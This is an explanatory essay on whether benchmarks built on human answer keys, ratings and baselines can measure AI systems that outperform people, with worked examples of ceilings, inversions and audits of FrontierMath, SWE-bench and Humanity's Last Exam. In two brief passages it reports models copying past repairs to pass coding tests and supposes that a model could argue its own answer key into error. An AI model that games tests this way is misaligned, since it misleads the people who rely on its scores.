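# Can benchmarks built on human judgement measure AI systems that outperform people?

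## Where human judgement enters a benchmark, and what superhuman means

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, made up of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) add in *Benchmarking is Broken* that a research community has to adopt the tasks and scoring rule as its common way of comparing methods. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and safety researchers check them for signs that a system needs stronger safeguards. Most benchmarks depend on people to write the questions, record the right answers, and mark the long responses that no simple program can mark. Often people also take the test themselves, so that the system's score can be compared with theirs.

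A human-judgement benchmark is a test whose score depends on answers, ratings, baselines or difficulty estimates that people supply. Such a test works well while people are better at the task than the machine. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen describes how fraud-detection models used to be judged by whether they matched professional fraud analysts, so they could be tested on transactions the analysts had labelled. Once a model outperforms the analysts, a mismatch between the model and a label no longer shows which of the two is wrong. Whether the test still measures anything then depends on the role people played in it.

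### One mathematics problem, four uses of people

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) collects 77 research-level problems from mathematicians. One concerns stable graphs, a kind of network that comes up in algebraic geometry. Each stable graph has a whole number g, called its genus. The solver has to find a closed formula (one with no long sum left to work out) for the number of stable graphs of genus g with exactly three edges, and then answer three follow-up questions by giving the count at g = 3, g = 8 and g = 10,000.

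The follow-up questions have numerical answers, so a program can compare the model's answers with the recorded ones, which form the answer key. The ground truth is the real number of stable graphs, whether or not anyone has counted them correctly. Much of the literature uses "ground truth" for both, which makes it easy to miss that a key can be wrong. Comparing answers with the key also takes some judgement. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* that if the key says (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞), "all real numbers except −4" should also be accepted. They used a language model to compare answers, and it agreed with human markers on 791 of 800.

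A person has to grade the formula and the argument for it. On IMProofBench, the problem's author does this, marking each solution from 0 to 3 without knowing which model wrote it. On the stable-graph problem, one model submitted a closed formula and got 3. Another got 2 for a formula that still required adding up terms from 1 to g, with a very brief sketch of the reasoning. When Schmitt and colleagues had several people mark the same solutions, the markers agreed on this score about 90% of the time, and rather less often on whether a solution was useful or insightful.

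Luong and colleagues had experts mark proofs of Olympiad-style problems from 0 to 7 because a correct final answer can come from a flawed argument. GPT-5 scored 65.6% on their short-answer problems and 20.0% on their harder set of proofs. The gap is large, but the two sets contain different problems, so it does not only reflect the difference between answering and proving.

To compare a model with mathematicians, we need a human baseline as well as the key and the marks. The baseline is the score people get on the same problems under stated conditions. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT that produced such a baseline. About forty strong undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access to answer 23 questions from FrontierMath. FrontierMath's problems range from upper-undergraduate exercises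 to ones that Fields medallists find hard.

Before any marking, somebody also decided that the stable-graph problem belonged in the test. Schmitt and colleagues ask authors for questions that need PhD-level insight, and a reviewer from the same field checks both correctness and difficulty. Luong and colleagues grade difficulty by comparison with the numbered problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. "IMO-easy" means comparable to Problem 1 or 4, and "IMO-hard" means comparable to Problem 3 or 6.

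Such choices can determine a ranking in advance. Wohnig and colleagues imagine two models that each solve half of all tasks of some kind. A test built only from tasks that model A solves and model B fails would show A far ahead, even though the two are equally able. They criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written questions, on similar grounds. Its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed, which they argue puts those five at a disadvantage against any new model.

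### Better than whom?

"Superhuman" means better at a stated task than a stated group of people, so the word is of little use until the group is named. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, point out that IBM's Deep Blue was called superhuman because of its match against Garry Kasparov. In language research, by contrast, the "human baseline" was often a majority vote among five crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks. Under the checklist in *BetterBench* (2024), benchmark makers should accordingly report human performance and say whether it comes from an average or expert group.

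Epoch AI's competition shows how much turns on this. The model o4-mini-medium, then the best AI system on FrontierMath, beat the average team. It lost to the eight teams pooled, where a problem counted as solved if any one team had solved it. The model was superhuman against one group and not against the other, on the same 23 questions. (The contest dates from 2025 and is no guide to current models.)

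Three groups matter for benchmarks: average raters, the best experts, and anyone at all who could check the work.

If a model is better than the average rater, the ratings, baselines and answer keys that ordinary users and hired annotators produce may be unreliable. The usual remedy is to hire more skilled people, which is expensive. An answer key that specialists wrote and checked is still reliable.

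When a model outperforms the best expert, benchmark makers can't hire anyone better. The human baseline suffers most, because the old score remains but no stronger people can sit the test and set a new one. Answer keys become doubtful wherever an expert had to work out the answer unaided, and good questions become scarce, since experts mostly write questions that they can solve. Expert ratings hold up better, because following a solution usually takes less skill than finding it. IMProofBench has 77 problems, 23 of which their authors describe as open research questions, and in December 2025 GPT-5 solved one of these. The literature contained no solution, but mathematicians could still recognise GPT-5's as correct.

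Human judgement can no longer support a benchmark when nobody can check the work. Raters cannot mark the answers, and nobody can confirm a proposed key or tell whether a question that every model fails is difficult or flawed. Huyen observes that most people can spot a mistake in a first grader's arithmetic, but few can spot one in PhD-level mathematics.

In another of Huyen's examples, a person may have to read a whole book to judge a fluent summary of it, even though writing the summary takes no exceptional ability. Work that a patient person could have produced can therefore take longer to check than anyone is willing to spend. Work that surpasses every expert can also be easy to check. If a model rewrites a program so that it runs faster than any expert's version, timing the program and running a set of test cases can largely confirm the improvement. A model does not pass the three groups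 in a fixed order.

### Ceilings and inversions

Validity is how well a score reflects the capability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where researchers needed tests for things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. Human error damages validity in two characteristic ways, which a small invented example illustrates.

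Suppose a test has 100 problems with short answers, and the key is wrong on 10 of them. Model A solves 60 problems, all among the 90 with a correct key. Model B solves all of those 90 and fails the other 10. Model C solves all 100. B's score depends on whether its 10 wrong answers match the wrong answers in the key.

| Model | Problems truly solved | Score if B's mistakes differ from the key's | Score if B makes the same mistakes as the key |
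|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 90 | 90 |

In the third column, B and C tie at 90 although C is better. This score is a ceiling, a level above which further gains in capability no longer show. In the last column, B has learned the same mistakes as the key's author, perhaps from the same textbooks, and it beats C by ten points while solving ten fewer problems. This is an inversion, in which the more capable model gets the lower score.

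Human raters can produce both a ceiling and an inversion even when there is no answer key. A rater who cannot follow an argument past a certain depth may create a ceiling by giving full marks to everything that looks sound up to that point. A rater who mistakes an unfamiliar but correct step for a blunder creates an inversion.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score too close together to be told apart. Saturation often occurs together with a ceiling, but the two are different. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical definition of saturation, in which the gap between the best model and the fifth best is within the noise and both are near the highest score yet observed. If the leading models bunch together at a low score, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end.

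They do not use human level as the criterion for saturation, because models can all pass the human baseline and still differ clearly from one another. By their index, 29 of 60 language benchmarks showed saturation. On a sound test, saturation may mean that the models have learned the task, so human error is not necessarily the cause.

This kind of monitoring can miss an inversion entirely. The scores in the last column of the table, 60, 100 and 90, are well spread out, so a saturation index would not detect a problem.

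A benchmark can still provide evidence about models' abilities after their scores saturate. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers took only questions that models had answered correctly and had a language model compare the written-out solutions in pairs. They used those comparisons to predict performance on harder questions, with about a fifth of the squared error of a baseline that treated every new model as average. The method underestimated the first reasoning models, which solved problems in a style that was new to the judge model.

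### From wins and marks to a measure of ability

When raters pick the better of two outputs, the raw data are wins and losses. The Bradley–Terry model turns these into strengths. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If A and B are equally strong, each has a 50% chance of winning. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, have the same form on a different scale. If A leads B by D points, A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). A 100-point lead gives A about a 64% chance, and a 400-point lead about 91%.

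LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a website where visitors compare the answers of two models, began with Elo ratings that changed after every comparison. Elo suits chess players because their form changes, so recent games should count for more. Later the same year, LMSYS switched to the Bradley–Terry model. Both formulas use only the differences between ratings, so the scale has no natural zero. Arena adds 1,000 points to its published coefficients to make them resemble chess ratings. A rating therefore describes how often a model wins against these opponents when these raters judge, and if the raters prefer the wrong answer, the model that gave it gets a higher rating.

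Item response theory uses the same formula, with a question in place of the opponent. A model of ability a answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)), and the method estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the table of right and wrong answers. Schmitt and colleagues mark solutions from 0 to 3, so they use a version with four levels. This lets them compare models even when mathematicians have not had time to mark every solution.

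The formula also explains why easy questions stop being informative. Two models with abilities 4 and 5 answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly 98.2% and 99.3% of the time, so it would take a great many such questions to tell them apart. On a question of difficulty 4.5, they succeed 38% and 62% of the time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) builds an economic model on this property, in which a question discriminates best when its difficulty is close to the ability of the leading AI models, and the cost of writing such questions rises at an increasing rate as those models improve. The increasing rate is an assumption, but a plausible one, since few people can write questions at that level.

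Item response theory does not need human difficulty labels, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own successes and failures. It still needs someone to decide which answers are right. In the invented test above, model C is marked wrong on the ten problems with an incorrect key, and a naive fit would rate those problems as the hardest in the set, or at least as harder than they are.

### Four ways for human understanding to run out

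In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduce the term "post-comprehension regime" for the situation in which current benchmarking methods can no longer detect real improvement in the best models. They propose a protocol for this regime in which models question and criticise one another and people settle only narrow disputes. At least one of four conditions holds in the regime.

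- **People cannot reliably write hard enough questions.** A useful question has to defeat current models, have a definite answer, and take a reasonable amount of work to write. FrontierMath reportedly took research mathematicians months for a few hundred problems. Making problems longer or more complicated tends, according to Marro and colleagues, to add ambiguity faster than difficulty.
- **People cannot verify the answers.** Even when a model offers a reference answer, nobody can confirm it in practice.
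- **People cannot judge whole solutions.** Confirming that every step of a 50-page proof holds may be hopeless, although checking one disputed step is often manageable.
- **People cannot tell difficulty from ambiguity.** A problem may look hard because it needs a new idea, because its wording leaves something out, because the person labelling it lacks background, or because it has no solution. Sorting these cases apart nearly amounts to solving the problem.

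Meeting one condition does not imply meeting the others. Mathematicians might run out of problems that the models cannot solve and still be able to mark the models' work on open questions. A derivation can be too long for anyone to follow and still end in a number that a computer can confirm, for instance by listing the stable graphs of genus 8. Two experts may disagree about which of two open problems is harder but easily recognise a solution to either.

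The conditions affect each other. Marro and colleagues point out that if nobody can verify answers, nobody can weed out bad questions either, so recruiting more question writers does not help. But "one or more" is a loose definition, and knowing that a field has entered the regime does not tell us which of its tests have failed.

Marro and colleagues support their claim that these conditions are approaching mainly with argument and with the speed at which models have saturated mathematics benchmarks. IMProofBench offers a partial check on the condition about writing questions. GPT-5.4 produced complete solutions to 49% of the problems it attempted there, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 46% and Claude Opus 4.6 to 32%. Mathematicians could still write problems that models of that generation failed to solve completely about half the time or more, and the same mathematicians could still mark the results. Schmitt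 and colleagues do not expect the present set to last and accept new problems on a rolling basis.

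## Answer keys written by people who make mistakes

A physics question in Humanity's Last Exam describes four stars and asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two of them. The answer key gave −√2, but the fraction cannot be negative because a cosine is never greater than 1. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traced the mistake to a slip in the last line of arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol gave the correct value, 2 − √2, but got no credit.

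One bad question in a long test does little harm. The effect of many depends on how often the key is wrong and on whether the models make the same mistakes.

### Independent mistakes put a ceiling on the score

Take a test of yes/no questions. Let m be the model's true accuracy and h the accuracy of the human-written key. Suppose for now that their mistakes are independent, so the model is no more likely to slip where the key is wrong than anywhere else. The model gets a mark whenever its answer matches the key. This happens when both are right, with probability mh. It also happens when both are wrong, with probability (1 − m)(1 − h), because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. So

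score = mh + (1 − m)(1 − h) = (1 − h) + (2h − 1)m.

With a key that is 95% right, a model that is always wrong scores 5% and a perfect model scores 95%. Each percentage point of real accuracy adds 0.9 points to the score. As long as the key is right more than half the time, a better model gets a higher score, but a perfect model's score only equals the key's own accuracy.

With four answer options and evenly spread mistakes, two wrong answers match only a third of the time, so the second term of the formula becomes (1 − m)(1 − h)/3. If the answer is a number or a formula, independent mistakes rarely match and the score is close to mh. The maximum score is h in every case.

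Anyone who knows how often the key is wrong can calculate a model's true accuracy from its measured score. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) does this for a more general case, in which a person accepts a share s of the correct answers and a share α of the wrong ones. If the model's true accuracy is θ, the person accepts a share r = sθ + α(1 − θ) of its answers, so θ = (r − α)/(s − α). The yes/no test is the case where s = h and α = 1 − h.

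Near the ceiling, this correction is very sensitive to the estimate of the key's accuracy. Suppose a model scores 93.5%. If the key is 95% right, the model's corrected accuracy is 98.3%, but if the key is 94% right, it is 99.4%. Lowering the estimate of the key's accuracy by one point cuts the model's estimated error rate from 1.7% to 0.6%. A longer test does not help, because it reduces chance variation but not the key's bias.

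### Shared mistakes can reverse the order

The next example drops the assumption that every model's mistakes are independent of the key's. A hypothetical test has 10,000 yes/no questions, and its key is right on 9,500. Model A is 99% accurate, and its mistakes are independent of the key's. Model B is 96% accurate, and 250 of its 400 mistakes are on the 500 questions where the key is also wrong.

| Model | Matches with the key where the key is right | Matches with the key where the key is wrong | Score | True accuracy |
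|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,405 | 5 | 94.1% | 99% |
| B | 9,350 | 250 | 96.0% | 96% |

B makes four times as many mistakes as A and scores almost two points higher. It also outscores a perfect model, which would get 95%. A model's score can differ from its true accuracy only because of the 500 questions with a wrong key. The model loses a mark for each of these it answers correctly and gains one for each mistake it shares with the key. B's 250 losses and 250 gains cancel, so its score happens to equal its accuracy.

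The correction formula gives B an accuracy of 101%, which is impossible, so we can tell that B's mistakes are not independent of the key's. A weaker model that copied the same share of the key's mistakes would get a corrected figure that was too high but still possible, so nobody would notice the error.

Models are most likely to share an answer key's mistakes when those mistakes follow a pattern. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a collection of 400,000 labelled documents used to train and test document classifiers. Nobody had specified where one category ended and the next began, so the same labelling errors recur in the training and test portions. Models trained on the collection learn these errors and assign the wrong labels with high confidence. Software that looks for bad labels by comparing them with a trained model's predictions therefore misses them. The study concludes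 that only human review can establish the error rate.

### Certifying a model without the true answers

When people label the same item differently, some of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, use such disagreements to test whether a model is more accurate than the average rater, without needing to know the true answers. They calculate an upper limit on the raters' average accuracy and a lower limit on the model's. If the model's lower limit is above the raters' upper limit, the model is more accurate.

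The raters' maximum comes from how often they agree with each other. Two raters always agree when both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that a rater is at least as likely to be right on items that another rater gets right, which is plausible because some items are easy for everyone. If the two raters have accuracies a₁ and a₂, both are then right at least a₁ × a₂ of the time, so they agree at least that often. Averaging over all pairs of raters turns these products into the square of the average accuracy, which gives

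average rater accuracy ≤ √(mean pairwise agreement).

Two equally good raters who agree on 81% of items cannot both be 91% accurate, because raters that accurate would agree on at least 83%.

The model's minimum comes from its agreement with the raters' pooled labels, usually their majority vote. Where the pooled label is right, a model that agrees with it is right as well. Where the pooled label is wrong, a model that agrees with it has made the same mistake. Xu and colleagues assume that on those items the model gives the true label at least as often as any particular wrong one. The matches it gains from shared mistakes then cannot outnumber the matches it loses by being right, and so

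model accuracy ≥ agreement with the pooled labels.

Suppose five raters label 10,000 items, each pair of raters agrees on 81% of them, and the model matches the majority label on 93%. The raters' approximate maximum is √0.81 = 0.90, which is below the model's 0.93. The strict maximum also counts each rater's agreement with themselves, which is always 100%. This applies to five of the 25 pairs, so the mean agreement is (5 × 1 + 20 × 0.81)/25 = 0.848, and the strict maximum is √0.848 = 0.921. Xu and colleagues prove their theorem for the strict maximum but use the approximate one to calculate confidence. The two converge as the number of raters grows.

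The conclusion in this example depends on whether the approximate or the strict maximum is used. Observed agreement on 10,000 items can differ from the long-run rate by chance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it is too high by t or more is at most e^(−2Nt²) for N items, and the same limit applies to its being too low. Xu and colleagues divide the gap between the two bounds into one allowance for error in the raters' agreement and another for error in the model's. Their simplest division gives 98.9% confidence that the model is better than the average rater when the approximate maximum is used. With the strict maximum, even the most favourable division gives about 11%, which is too low to support that conclusion, and reaching 99% would take roughly 75,000 items.

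The approximate maximum can be too low only when the raters differ in accuracy, and then usually by very little. If the five raters' accuracies had a standard deviation of five percentage points, their true average could exceed 0.90, but by less than 0.001. Someone who believes the raters are about equally good can therefore accept the 99% figure, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

The choice between the approximate and strict maximum also matters for the published results. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a 2020 model called SemBERT matched the pooled labels 91.9% of the time. The approximate maximum for the five annotators was 87.9%, and Xu and colleagues report more than 99.9% confidence that SemBERT was superhuman, meaning better than the average annotator. With the strict maximum of 90.4%, the same calculation gives about 70% confidence.

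Both assumptions can fail. Two raters who are each 80% accurate, but know different subjects and never err on the same item, agree on 60% of items. The approximate maximum is then √0.60 ≈ 77%, which is below their real accuracy. The assumption about the model is the more serious problem for modern systems, because a model trained on human labels may copy their errors. Suppose the pooled labels are wrong on 5% of items, and a model repeats four fifths of those errors and answers the rest correctly. If it also errs on 1.5% of all items where the pooled labels are right, it agrees with the labels 97.5% of the time. The method would put its accuracy at 97.5% or more, but its real accuracy is 94.5%.

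Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions on two artificial tasks, in which people and models had to name the most common colour or shape in a picture. The right answers were known because a program had generated the pictures, and both assumptions held. But these models had trained on other generated pictures and not on the annotators' labels, so they could not copy human errors. The language models that the method certified, however, had trained on human labels.

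Training on human labels does not always pass on the labellers' errors. Xu and colleagues cite a 1970 study by Goldberg in which a simple model trained to imitate experts' predictions predicted better than the experts did. This is probably because imitation averages out the experts' random errors, though it keeps their consistent ones. Xu and colleagues advise users to check the assumptions against a small set of trusted answers where these exist.

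Even when the assumptions hold, the method cannot measure how far a model outperforms people. Suppose there are two possible labels and the majority vote is right on 93% of items. A perfect model then agrees with the vote 93% of the time, and a model with a few errors of its own can score about the same. In the worked example, the certified advantage over the average rater can never exceed three points, although a perfect model would be at least eight points ahead even by the strict maximum. The method also compares the model only with the average rater, so a model can pass the test and still be less accurate than the majority vote or than one careful specialist.

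### What audits have found

The accuracy of a key is rarely known until someone checks it. Experts vetted FrontierMath's problems before release, but in May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI planned a thorough human review, and on 12 June it replaced the set with a corrected version. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 42% of the original 350 problems had errors, and Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. The hardest tier was only slightly better, with 19 of its 50 problems corrected or removed.

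Software benchmarks use test programs instead of written answers. SWE-bench gives a model a problem from a real software project and runs tests on its repair. Developers wrote the tests with their own repair in mind, so a different repair may work and still fail the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to abandon SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that human reviewers had approved. According to Useful Machines, a website that summarised the announcement, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

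That is 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If correct fixes failed on all 82, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so part of the recent slowdown in scores may have come from the test. This calculation is rough because a correct fix can still pass on a faulty problem, and OpenAI chose problems that were likely to be faulty.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Later the same year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. According to the news site NeuronFeed, the estimate refers to the 731 public tasks, which would mean about 220 are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* lists the faults as tests that were too strict, descriptions that were too vague and instructions that misled the models.

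Strict tests can place a worse model above a better one, as well as limit how high models can score. The Decoder also reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. When a test accepts only one way of writing the code, a model that copies the repair passes, but a model that works out its own can fail.

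Humanity's Last Exam has had the most thorough public checking. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each problem, answer and worked solution separately, and several models attempted each question eight times to flag suspicious ones. In-house experts then decided on each question and passed 668 unchanged. Where a question looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections and the in-house experts settled on a final version, which produced 1,143 repaired questions. The remaining 689 stayed undecided.

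The number of repairs overstates the damage to scores, because many changed only the worked solution, which isn't used in marking. Zhai and colleagues report each model's gain on the whole test and its gain on questions with a changed problem or answer. Dividing the first by the second suggests that these questions make up about 26% of the text-only exam. All the authors work for Alibaba, and two of its Qwen models were among those tested. Models, as well as outside experts, could propose repairs.

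The latest audit, by Ansari and colleagues in September 2026, covers the exam's 202 text-only physics questions. GPT-5.6-Sol had up to five attempts at each, and on 98 questions every attempt was originally marked wrong. Physics PhD students reviewed these 98 failures and attributed 86 to a faulty question or key, four to the program that compared answers, and eight to the model. After the reviewers removed those 86 questions, the model's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

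The way they chose questions for review partly explains the size of the rise. If GPT-5.6-Sol had earned nothing on the 86 questions, removing them would have lifted its score to about 82%. So the result depends on whether the reviewers were right to blame the questions. Two people reviewed 84 of the 98 questions and disagreed on 24. In 13 of these, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model. A third review settled each disagreement.

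Another part of the same study avoids this difficulty. CMT-Benchmark has 50 questions written by specialists in condensed-matter theory, the physics of solids and liquids. Reviewers checked every question, regardless of how the model had answered, and were told to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. They found faults in 30 questions, repaired 29 and removed one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on almost the same set of questions.

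Audits also differ in what they count as a fault. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or unphysical reference answers in 16 of 99 physics questions from the exam. Ansari and colleagues found faults in at least 43% of theirs, but they also counted ambiguous questions and missing assumptions. One question in the smaller review asks how long a material will last under repeated stress, and the answer depends on a maximum number of cycles. The key assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice. Whether this makes the key wrong is partly a matter of definition, but a model that uses one million gets no credit either way.

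### Whether rankings survive

Many benchmark users only want to know which model is better, and a poor answer key can be good enough for that. If the key's errors are independent of the models' errors, the difference between two models' scores is (2h − 1) times the difference between their accuracies, where h is the fraction of the key's answers that are correct. A key that is 95% correct shrinks a two-point lead to 1.8 points. The order stays the same, but a test needs about 23% more questions to detect the smaller lead with the same confidence. If new questions are cheap enough, adding them may make more sense than perfecting the old key.

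This may be one reason flawed benchmarks have been so useful. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) introduces the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has studied where benchmarks went wrong and why they have driven progress anyway.

Several audits support the claim about rankings. Epoch AI found that the FrontierMath corrections raised scores and left rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of its posts. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 612 answer keys without seeing the answers of the twelve models being tested. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published keys, upheld 125 of Claude's objections. Dropping these questions raised every model's score by two to three points and changed the ranking only by breaking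 one tie. This audit relied on models, and clinicians have not yet reviewed the flagged questions.

Zhai and colleagues give results for seven models on the original and corrected versions of Humanity's Last Exam. The last two columns cover only the questions whose problem or answer changed.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
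|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Correcting the exam leaves the overall ranking of the models unchanged, but on the changed questions GPT-5.2 moves from third place to first. The overall ranking is stable because the models were far apart on the other questions, so its stability is not evidence that the key's errors affected every model equally. If those errors had been independent of the models' errors, correcting them should have widened the gaps between models. Instead, the gap between first and last shrank slightly, from 20.5 points to 19.2. This could mean that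 the stronger models shared more of the key's mistakes, but the repairs also changed the wording of some questions, so we can't tell from the scores alone.

Corrections are more likely to change the order of closely matched models. On CMT-Benchmark, Kimi K3, a model with openly available weights, led GPT-5.6-Sol by half a point before the corrections. Afterwards it trailed GPT-5.6-Sol by three points and had also fallen behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The benchmark has only 50 questions, so chance could account for these changes. On PHYBench, a set of 100 physics problems, GPT-5.6-Sol went from last of three models to first. The main cause was a marking program that rejected P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same number. Ansari and colleagues had also removed questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed, which favours that model in the comparison.

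The argument from rankings is therefore weakest for the best models. As they approach perfect accuracy, the real differences between them shrink to a point or two, and a worse model can rank above a better one by sharing slightly more of the key's mistakes. Some decisions also depend on a model's absolute ability. OpenAI uses coding evaluations to help decide whether a model is safe to release, and a correct ranking is little help if the scores understate every model's ability.

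### Revised keys and better experts

Benchmark makers can also keep correcting the key. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes audit-then-score, a procedure Amazon researchers developed for checking claims in AI-written research reports. They asked specialists with PhD-level training to verify claims in their own fields, and mixed in claims whose answers the researchers already knew. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly. The researchers blame the difficulty of the task rather than a lack of expertise, since checking a single claim can mean reading several long papers.

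Under audit-then-score, a model that disagrees with the key has to submit evidence and a written argument. A human expert can act as auditor and compare this with the reasons recorded for the existing answer. If the model has the better case, the auditor changes the key before scoring. Amazon Science reports that accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9% after four rounds. If we treat the claims as simply true or false and errors as independent, the agreement formula implies that a ten-point difference between two models would appear as about two points with the first key and about eight with the revised one.

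However, an audit that checks only the questions where a model disagrees with the key cannot find mistakes that the model and the key share, which are the ones that cause inversions. The physics audit of Humanity's Last Exam could not find them either, because its reviewers looked only at answers that the original marking had rejected. Checking a random sample of answers marked correct would help. The medical audit included 60 questions that all twelve models had answered in line with the key, and its figures imply that at most six of these had a faulty key. Since the auditor was a language model, it may have missed errors that language models tend to share.

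Frequent revision also breaks the comparison with older results. After Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, earlier models needed new scores, and it produced them for a selection of those models. If the model under test proposes changes to its own answer key, it can also gain marks with a persuasive but wrong argument. The hidden claims with known answers help guard against this, but they require questions that somebody can answer with certainty.

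More careful checking would probably help more than hiring better experts. Specialists already wrote FrontierMath and CMT-Benchmark, and many of the faults were slips or missing assumptions that another specialist could recognise. The economic model of question-writing discussed earlier predicts that expert judgement will become steadily more expensive as AI improves. Its evidence that such work commands a premium comes from micro1, a platform for professionals who do evaluation work, and micro1 has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

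These audits could work because people were still able to tell, on checking, whether the key or the model was right. Where people can't tell, a revised key is no more trustworthy than the original. They can't yet tell for the 689 undecided questions in Humanity's Last Exam, more than a quarter of the test. Zhai and colleagues have published these questions with a note of the expertise each would need, and some involve disagreements that their experts could not resolve.

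## Ratings and preferences given by people

Benchmark makers can't write an answer key for tasks like drafting a wedding speech or planning a factory closure, because many different responses could be good. Instead, they ask people to score each response or choose the better of two. Raters don't need to know the ideal response in advance, but they can only judge what they notice, which is a problem when a model's mistakes are harder to see than its writing style.

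### From a vote to a rating

The best-known benchmark of this kind is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of how companies privately test models there, counted over 3 million votes in the site's first two years. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

Suppose a visitor asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. Model A's answer is a two-sentence no, while Model B's is a yes with headings, bullet points and a friendly closing line. The visitor can ask follow-up questions before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

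According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena discards most repeats of very common prompts, which removes about a tenth of all votes. It also drops conversations where the visitor tries to find out which model is answering, and votes from people whose choices look arbitrary. It then gives less weight to very common pairings and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the remaining votes.

If A is right about the medicines, a visitor who is a pharmacist will probably choose it. A visitor who knows no pharmacology can compare only the length, clarity, confidence and tone of the answers, and may well choose B. The rating therefore measures voters' preferences based on the differences they can see.

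### How the more accurate model can lose

Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose A is right on 99% of prompts and B on 95%, and their errors are independent. Only A is right on 0.99 × 0.05 = 4.95% of prompts, and only B is right on 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.95%. Voters notice a quarter of these cases and then pick the correct answer. Otherwise they choose by style, which favours B by 60 to 40. A's share of the votes is

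¼ × 4.95% + 40% × (1 − ¼ × 5.9%) = 1.2% + 39.4% = 40.6%.

On the Elo scale, this puts A about 66 points below B, although B makes five times as many mistakes.

More attentive voters would barely change the result. On 94.1% of prompts, the models are both right or both wrong, so style decides the vote and A wins 40% of the time. Only A is right on another 4.95%. Even if voters noticed every case in which only one model was right, A would win 4.95% + 40% × 94.1% = 42.6% of votes and still trail by 52 Elo points.

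Visible errors affect votes less as both models improve, because there are fewer prompts on which only one of them is right. In every row of the next table, B makes five times as many mistakes as A, and 60% of voters who see no difference in correctness prefer B for its style.

| Accuracy of A and B | Prompts where only one is right | A's votes if voters notice a quarter of these | A's votes if voters notice all of these |
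|---|---|---|---|
| 92% and 60% | 41.6% | 45.0% | 60.2% |
| 96% and 80% | 22.4% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| 99% and 95% | 5.9% | 40.6% | 42.6% |
| 99.8% and 99% | 1.2% | 40.1% | 40.5% |

The last column assumes that voters never miss a difference in correctness. They rank the two models correctly in the first row and incorrectly in the third, although their attention and taste are the same in both. As the models' mistakes become rare, A's share of the votes approaches the 40% it would get on style alone.

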